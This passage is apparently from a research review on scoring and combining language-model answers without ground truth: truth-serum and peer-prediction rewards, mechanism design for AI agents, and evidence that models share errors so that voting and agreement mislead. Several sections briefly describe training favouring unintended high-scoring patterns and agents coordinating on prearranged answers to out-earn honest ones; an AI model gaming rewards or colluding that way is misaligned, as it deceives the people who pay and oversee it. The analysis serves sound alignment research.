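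The benefit varied widely among models. On the true-or-false test, BTS training made little difference to Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Phi-3-mini improved only when Mytsyk and colleagues used the correct answers to choose a version from before it collapsed. In conversations where a simulated user pushed back repeatedly, all five models held their position longer on average, and the change was statistically significant for three. But in two of the three kinds of conversation, a model could do well by never varying its answer.

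Developers who have correct answers can get the same result with less computing. Training on examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the correct answer reduced the share of changed answers to 1% and used about one eightieth of the computing. The BTS reward is therefore most useful where correct answers are scarce.

### Rewards in training and rewards in prompts

The models in these experiments don't need to understand how they are scored. Training on a score makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether or not the model could explain why they score well. The danger is that training will favour any high-scoring pattern, including ones the designer didn't intend. When the scores are used only to rank finished answers, the models don't need to respond to the scores at all. The incentive theorems then have little bearing on the result, which depends on whether honest answers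 from those particular models happen to score well.

A payer who describes the rule in a prompt relies on much more, because the model has to understand the rule, aim for a high score and work out which response earns the most. Qiu and colleagues say that a model reasoning about how to maximise its score would also have an incentive to be honest, but their experiments don't test this. Mytsyk and colleagues support treating responses as if they came from rational respondents by citing evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can apply Bayesian reasoning to data in a prompt. Those transformers were trained specifically to do this, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary chat models.

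*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether models find the best strategy from a description alone. It used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy. When the item was worth between $0 and $49 to the bidder, four models underbid by $0.50 to $5.30 on average.

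Prompting the models to form beliefs about the other bidders raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. Prompting them to think about what the others believe gave an error of $3.87, a change that could be due to chance. Explaining the rule reduced the error. Telling the models that their bid decides whether they win, not what they pay, lowered it from $3.20 to $1.95, and setting out the possible outcomes lowered it to $1.29. In a stricter check across the four model families, neither these improvements nor the increase from the first prompt was statistically significant.

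Some mentions of other agents went with better bids. Bids improved when the prompt said that all bidders knew the rules and knew that the others knew them, though this improvement was also uncertain under the stricter check. The models' written plans poorly reflected their bids. Bids improved after the advice about winning and paying, but none of the 600 plans written after that advice repeated its point.

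Zhu and colleagues chose older models that made mistakes, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and note that more capable ones had little room to improve. An auction is also an easier setting than peer prediction. A bidder with a dominant strategy doesn't need to consider its opponents, so thinking about them can only distract it. Under most peer-prediction rules, honesty gives a model the best expected score only if others are honest, so a model that reasons about its score has to think about them. A payer could instead tell the models that honesty will give them the best score, as Weaver and Prelec told people, but that advice is sound only if the other participants are likely to be honest.

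The determinant rule requires less of an agent, because under its assumptions honesty is optimal whatever the others do. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) bases its scores on determinants. Mytsyk and colleagues describe the method as training-free, meaning that it leaves the models' weights unchanged. The scores can then affect the result only in other ways, such as by giving high-scoring models more influence or by being reported in a prompt.

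A determinant score doesn't require meta-predictions or an expert. But like the other peer scores, it would reward two models that make the same errors more than two that have independent information.

### Beliefs about other agents

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask what a designer could achieve with AI agents that do reason strategically. In their theory, an agent's type includes its preferences, its abilities and its beliefs, including what it believes about other agents' types and about their beliefs in turn. Each agent reports a type, and the designer tells it what to do. The agent's reward is then

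Λ × [2p(others' reports) − Σp²] − the agent's own gain from the action,

where p is the probability that the reported type gives to the others' types, the sum runs over all the types they might have, and Λ is a large constant. Any action other than the prescribed one brings an unlimited penalty. The bracket is a proper score, so an honest report earns the most on average. The deduction removes the agent's own interest in the outcome.

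In their example, two agents each have a high or a low signal. Both signals are high if the state of the world is 1, and one is high and the other low if it is 0. The two states are equally likely. The designer wants the agents' actions to match the state, but each agent prefers to act as if the state were 1. An agent with a high signal believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent's signal is high, while an agent with a low signal is certain that the other's is high. With Λ = 1, the high-signal agent expects a score of 5/9 if it is honest and 1/3 if it lies, and the low-signal agent expects 1 if it is honest and 7/9 if it lies. Both agents therefore report honestly, and their two reports together reveal the state.

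Bergemann and colleagues prove that such rewards can support any plan the agents can carry out, provided there are at least two agents and no two possible types of the same agent hold the same beliefs about the others. The last condition is demanding, because the score can't distinguish two versions of a model that have different aims but the same beliefs about their peers.

The designer must also know what each type believes. Qiu and colleagues avoid that requirement by taking the probabilities from an expert, but an expert can be wrong. The proof further assumes that the designer can raise rewards without limit, which the training methods described above don't allow. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so multiplying them all by a constant has no effect, and preference pairs record only which answer scored higher.

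Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark and say it is unknown whether current AI agents have sophisticated beliefs about one another's beliefs. More capable agents might fit the theory better, but they might also be better at finding ways to coordinate. Qiu and colleagues tell the expert in its prompt that the participants answer independently, without seeing each other's responses. Agents that can communicate don't need a shortcut such as counting letters to coordinate. Under mutual-information payments, they could earn more than honest agents by agreeing on a random list of answers in advance.

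## Shared errors in groups of language models

Language models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so they often give matching answers even when they don't communicate. A payer without ground truth may take a shared error for independent confirmation.

### Why a shared error looks like confirmation

Suppose A and B still share the newspaper, which is right 80% of the time, and a new agent, E, always knows the correct answer, so E disagrees with A and B on 20% of questions. Under mutual-information payments with A as the peer, E earns 0.278 bits per question and B earns 1 bit. B earns more even though it adds nothing to A's report and E could correct all of A's errors.

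The payer can't fix this with a better formula if it uses only the reports. If A and B were always right and E were wrong 20% of the time, A and B would still always match, and E would still disagree with them on one question in five. The reports would have the same statistics, so the payments would be the same in both cases. More agents with the same newspaper would make its errors look better supported, and a developer who used such scores as training rewards would reinforce those errors.

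Meta-predictions can separate the two cases only if E expects the others to be wrong and predicts their answers accordingly, as people who know about Harrisburg do. If every agent believes the newspaper, no agent can supply that prediction.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace. They counted how often two models chose the same option on questions both got wrong, because two accurate models agree on many other questions even if their errors are independent. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, made a similar comparison between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions.

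| Models compared | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models on Helm | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models on HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 15 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 14 | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 of 12 | 27% |

The chance figure for the leaderboards assumes that models pick at random among the wrong options, while Ding's allows for each model's preference for certain letters. Neither accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. People with nothing in common would also tend to choose those options, so shared training may not explain the whole gap. Ding's samples are small, and the result for Opus could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

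Problems without listed options give stronger evidence of shared errors, because two models are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer by chance. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) examined problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH in *Consensus is Not Verification*. On 53% of the problems that several models got wrong, the models converged on the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also looked at what makes errors more alike. On HuggingFace, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and about 8 points higher for two with the same basic architecture. On Helm, it was about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for two average models, while sharing a company added only 2 points. More accurate models may agree more partly because the questions that the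 best models still miss are more likely to contain a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

These overlaps distort any score that uses one model's answers in place of the truth. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers and found that this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because errors they shared with it counted as correct. The overstatement was often larger for models from the same company as the grader.

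Models' forecasting errors seem even more strongly correlated, but the usual measure exaggerates the correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Because the outcome is the same for every model, it raises the correlation even when the forecasts are unrelated. Two forecasters who independently drew each probability at random between 0 and 100% would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half the events happened. The reported correlations are therefore weak evidence of shared reasoning. A clearer sign is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Combining their forecasts into an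 average would not correct this bias.

### Correct answers that a vote loses

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published in October 2026, gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. The models had no internet access or other tools. The number of questions answered correctly was:

| | Correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
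| Majority vote of 15 models | 257 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 276 | 90.5% |
| At least one model correct | 300 | 98.4% |

On 43 questions, at least one model gave the correct answer but the vote discarded it. That number is an upper limit on the unique correct information that voting lost, because some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Fifteen agents guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct answer on 98.7% of questions, so the models' 98.4% is not, on its own, evidence of what they know.

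The best model answered 19 more questions correctly than the vote did, so the vote was wrong on at least 19 questions that this model got right. In total, the vote was wrong on 43 questions that at least one model got right. Voting therefore lost between 19 and 43 correct answers, or 6 to 14% of the questions. Only one to three models were right on 22 of the 43 questions, while at least four were right on the other 21.

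When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues don't say whether this average includes questions that only one model missed, which would raise it. They conclude that no rule without an answer key can recover the lost answers, but majority voting is the only rule they report testing. The models' accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%, so a rule that gave more weight to the more accurate models might have done better.

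### Five voting rules without an answer key

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested more rules, on five open models with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters. They drew 25 responses from each model to every question, which gave 125 votes when they pooled the models. They also asked for a confidence rating and for a prediction of what percentage of language models would give each answer. They then chose an answer in five ways:

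- by majority vote;
- by taking the response with the highest stated confidence;
- by weighting each vote by its stated confidence;
- by weighting each vote by its predicted popularity;
- by the surprisingly popular (SP) rule.

All the questions had two possible answers. There were 100 each from BoolQ (factual questions), Com2Sense (whether an everyday scenario makes sense) and a new set of forecasting questions about events after the models' training. Another 35 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. No rule was consistently more accurate than a single response. The results for one model, GPT-OSS-120B, show the pattern:

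| Questions | Single response | Majority of 25 responses | SP rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80.1% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Com2Sense | 65.0% | 41.2% | 45.8% |
| Forecasting | 49.3% | 45.4% | 50.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7% | 8.7% | 8.4% |

The forecasting results don't show that shared errors were the problem. Each model was right about half the time, as a coin toss would be, so the models may have had no knowledge for any rule to extract, even if their errors were independent.

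The Com2Sense results look wrong. If single responses are right 65% of the time and the majority only 41%, the responses must be fairly evenly split on most of the questions where the majority fails. A new set of responses would then often produce a different majority. But when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, the most common answer changed on only 1.5% of Com2Sense questions. An error in extracting or counting the answers would explain both figures better than a failure of voting.

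The models predicted one another's answers better than they judged their own correctness. If every model predicted the vote exactly, no answer would be surprisingly popular, and the SP rule could not select one. The SP theorem also assumes that respondents predict the answers of the group that is voting, but the question asked about "language models" in general.

### Agreement about random strings

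Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree only because they have learned the same facts. They showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each, although there was no question to answer. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models match only as often as expected from how often each model picks each letter, and 1 if they always match. Kappa reached 0.35 for some pairs.

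If two such models used all four letters equally often and their disagreements followed no pattern, they would match 51% of the time instead of 25%. Mutual-information payments would then give each about 0.23 bits per question, more than five times what A and C earn from one another for real but independent knowledge. The random string thus acts as a signal that the models share without effort or planning.

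Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to tendencies built into the models rather than to shared facts. A simpler shared habit, such as choosing a letter that appears in the string, could also produce it. In either case, a payer who relies on agreement alone could pay for answers that don't reflect knowledge.

### Reversing the surprisingly popular rule

On the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the SP rule's answer was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the rule tended to select wrong answers on these questions. But in an appendix they cite the same benchmark as one where the rule "yields large gains".

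The 80% is weak evidence about the SP rule, because reversing almost any rule would have worked. GPT-OSS-120B's majority answer was right 8.7% of the time, so the opposite answer was right 91.3% of the time. Even for Gemma-3-4B, whose majority answer was right most often, the opposite was right 71.3% of the time. An uninformed model would be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so scores this far below half suggest that the questions were unusually misleading to language models, perhaps because the people who compiled them kept the ones that models failed.

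A payer could exploit this only by knowing in advance that the questions were misleading. On BoolQ, reversing the majority would have turned 80% accuracy into 20%. The subset is also small, with only 35 questions, so 80% is 28 questions. Still, it shows that models from different developers can be wrong together on most of a set of questions, so no rule can safely treat their agreement as proof.

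### The truth serum and code reviews

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) as a way to combine answers rather than to pay for them. Four language models judged 871 code-review items. The SP rule and every version of BTS that Liu tried were about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting. A test with 150 questions from three general benchmarks showed the same pattern.

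One point is about nine items, but Liu finds the difference statistically significant. The p-values, from 0.0039 to 0.031, match what an exact test would give if BTS changed six to nine correct answers to wrong ones and corrected none. If so, BTS almost never changed whether the group was right.

BTS did better on calibration, reducing expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 21 to 32%. Liu attributes both results to BTS pulling the group's confidence away from the extremes. Models that share their training agree too often, so the raw vote makes the group look too certain. Any adjustment that lowers an overconfident group's confidence will improve its calibration, so this result alone doesn't show that the models' meta-predictions identified the doubtful answers.

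Liu concludes that BTS is more useful for estimating confidence than for replacing the vote. A payer could therefore keep the majority's answer and use the BTS score to decide which items a person should check.

### Weighting models by how often they agree

Ai and colleagues' methods beat majority voting without an answer key or predictions from the models. They use "second-order information", meaning how often each pair of models gives each combination of answers over many questions.

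Their starting point is the best rule for a payer who knows each model's accuracy. If the models' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed, this rule, called Optimal Weight, gives each vote the weight

wᵢ = ln[(K − 1)xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)],

where xᵢ is the accuracy of model i and K is the number of options. With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time has 0.41, so the better model outvotes five of the weaker ones. The formula also assumes that someone has shuffled the options, so that each is equally likely to be correct.

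Without ground truth, the payer has to estimate each model's accuracy. One version, OW-L, finds the accuracies that best explain how often the models' answers match. Another, OW-I, produces provisional answers with a second rule, then counts how often each model agrees with them. In a related approach, *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends the Dawid-Skene model, a standard method for crowdsourced labels that estimates the workers' reliability and the correct answers together.

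The second rule is Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP). The ordinary SP rule subtracts from an answer's votes the number expected given what each model answered. ISP instead subtracts the number expected if each model had given a different answer. With two options, SP becomes a vote weighted by how often each model disagrees with the others, and ISP becomes a vote weighted by how often it agrees. If errors are independent, more accurate models agree with the others more often, so ISP gives them more weight.

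If models share errors, ISP favours the duplicates. Take A and B with their shared newspaper, and C and D, which are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors:

| Rule | Weight of A and of B | Weight of C and of D | Choice when A and B oppose C and D | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | tie, broken at random | 81.3% |
| SP | 0.25 | 0.39 | C and D | 82.6% |
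| ISP | 0.75 | 0.61 | A and B | 80.0% |

When the two pairs disagree, C and D are right 58% of the time, because A and B share one source. ISP always gives the same answer as the newspaper. OW-L would also fail here. Because A and B always match, it would estimate that they are almost always right.

Ai and colleagues prove that ISP is better than majority voting, and majority voting better than SP, as measured by the correct answer's average lead over its expected votes. A larger average lead doesn't always mean more correct choices. In the example above, the average lead is 1.38 votes for ISP, 1 for majority voting and 0.62 for SP, but SP is the most accurate and ISP the least. Ai and colleagues extend their results to models whose errors are not independent, but those results don't guarantee higher accuracy either.

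However, the methods worked on real questions. Ai and colleagues combined four models from different families on three tasks: picking the preferred of two chatbot answers (UltraFeedback), answering exam questions (MMLU), and predicting which women would drop out of a telephone health programme (ARMMAN).

| Task | Majority vote | ISP | OW-L and OW-I | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
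| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

They also tried every combination of one model, strong or weak, from each family, which gave 48 comparisons over the three tasks. OW-L beat majority voting in 47 of them, and ISP beat it in 46. Both also beat it when all eight models voted together, including pairs from the same family.

The gains come from learning which models to trust. Each model's weight is the same for every question, so the weights can't show when the trusted models are wrong together. Ai and colleagues tested this on 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. Optimal Weight raised accuracy on these questions only from 17% to 25%.

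### Why the results differ

The studies largely agree that the SP rule does not reliably beat majority voting. Liu found it slightly less accurate. Ai and colleagues simulated four independent models, with accuracies from 60% to 90%, choosing between two options. SP scored 79.9%, majority voting 85.1% and ISP 90.5%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no reliable gain from SP. The studies disagree about whether any rule that doesn't use an answer key can beat majority voting.

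The two studies differ mainly in how they combined the models' answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues weighted votes by the models' reports of their own confidence or of an answer's popularity. They didn't test weighting by accuracies estimated from past agreement, the kind of method that worked for Ai and colleagues.

The sample in *Consensus is Not Verification* may also have been too small to detect gains of the size reported by Ai and colleagues, which were between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points with four strong models. With 100 questions, the margin of error for each rule was about 8 to 10 points in either direction.

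A third difference between the tasks is how often the models are right. Estimating accuracy from agreement works only if the models are right more often than chance, which Ai and colleagues assume. Independent models that are right 20% of the time agree exactly as often as models that are right 80% of the time. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, OW-L would therefore greatly overestimate the models' accuracy and choose the wrong answers with confidence. The choice of models probably explains less, because the gains appeared in nearly every combination of strong and weak models. A direct test would apply all of these rules to the same large set of responses.

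### Ways to diversify a group

**Different model families.** Turkmen and colleagues measured how errors are related among 12 models on medical questions. They represent each model by a hidden score with a normal distribution, and the model makes an error when its score falls below a threshold. The correlation between scores was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families. They prove that with equally accurate and equally correlated models, the error rate can't fall below

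Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ),

however many models vote. Here a is each model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, the limit is about 17% with a correlation of 0.75 and 10% with a correlation of 0.45. Mixing families should therefore help, but adding ever more models can't remove the remaining errors. The benefit also depends on the task. Correlations between families were 0.6 to 0.7 on MMLU, and the average correlation was 0.90 when the models judged whether film reviews were positive.

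Raising a model's sampling temperature makes its responses more varied but does little to correct its misconceptions. Going from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of the cases that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues checked. Ding's study used 50 responses to each science question, sampled at a temperature of 1.0. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's responses agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. Repeated sampling can remove random slips, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Ding also found that stopping once the responses agreed used 60% fewer samples with no more errors.

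**Choosing models for low redundancy.** Turkmen and colleagues add models one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest conditional mutual information. If a model's errors are equally likely whichever answer is correct, that gain has three parts:

gain = I(X; M) − I(M; S) + I(error of M; errors of S),

where X is the correct answer, M is the new model's answer and S is the answers already collected. For C joining A, this gives 0.119 − 0.042 + 0 = 0.077 bits. For B joining A, it gives 0.278 − 1 + 0.722 = 0.

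The last term means that correlated errors can be useful. Suppose a model makes every mistake that A makes and is also wrong on another 20% of questions. It is right only 60% of the time, but whenever it disagrees with A, A must be right, so it adds 0.073 bits to A's answer. A model with the same accuracy and independent errors would add only 0.019. A rule that only penalises similarity leaves out this term. In the medical test, such a rule soon picked some of the weakest models in the pool, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

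The full method had an error rate of 16.3% with five models, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On MMLU with six models, the rates were 14.1% and 14.9%. These improvements are modest, and the payer needs ground truth to obtain them. Turkmen and colleagues used the correct answers to 80% of the questions to choose the models and to learn how to combine them. Very large groups did worse because even that many answers were too few to learn reliably what each combination of votes meant.

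Giving models different sources is the most direct way to create independent signals, but of the approaches discussed here, it has the least evidence. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues propose search tools and training on separate data but test neither. Two of the hardest Colombian questions show what a source could add. Both concerned a government resolution that the prompts didn't include. On one question, none of the 15 models answered correctly, and on the other, only one did.

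A model with access to the resolution could probably answer both, but the other 14 would outvote it, and it would earn less under peer scoring than the models that shared a wrong answer. If the payer gave the resolution to all 15, most would probably answer correctly, but the payer would pay for the same information 15 times if it scored each model separately. The payer could instead give the resolution to one model, ask it to quote the relevant passage, and check the quotation.
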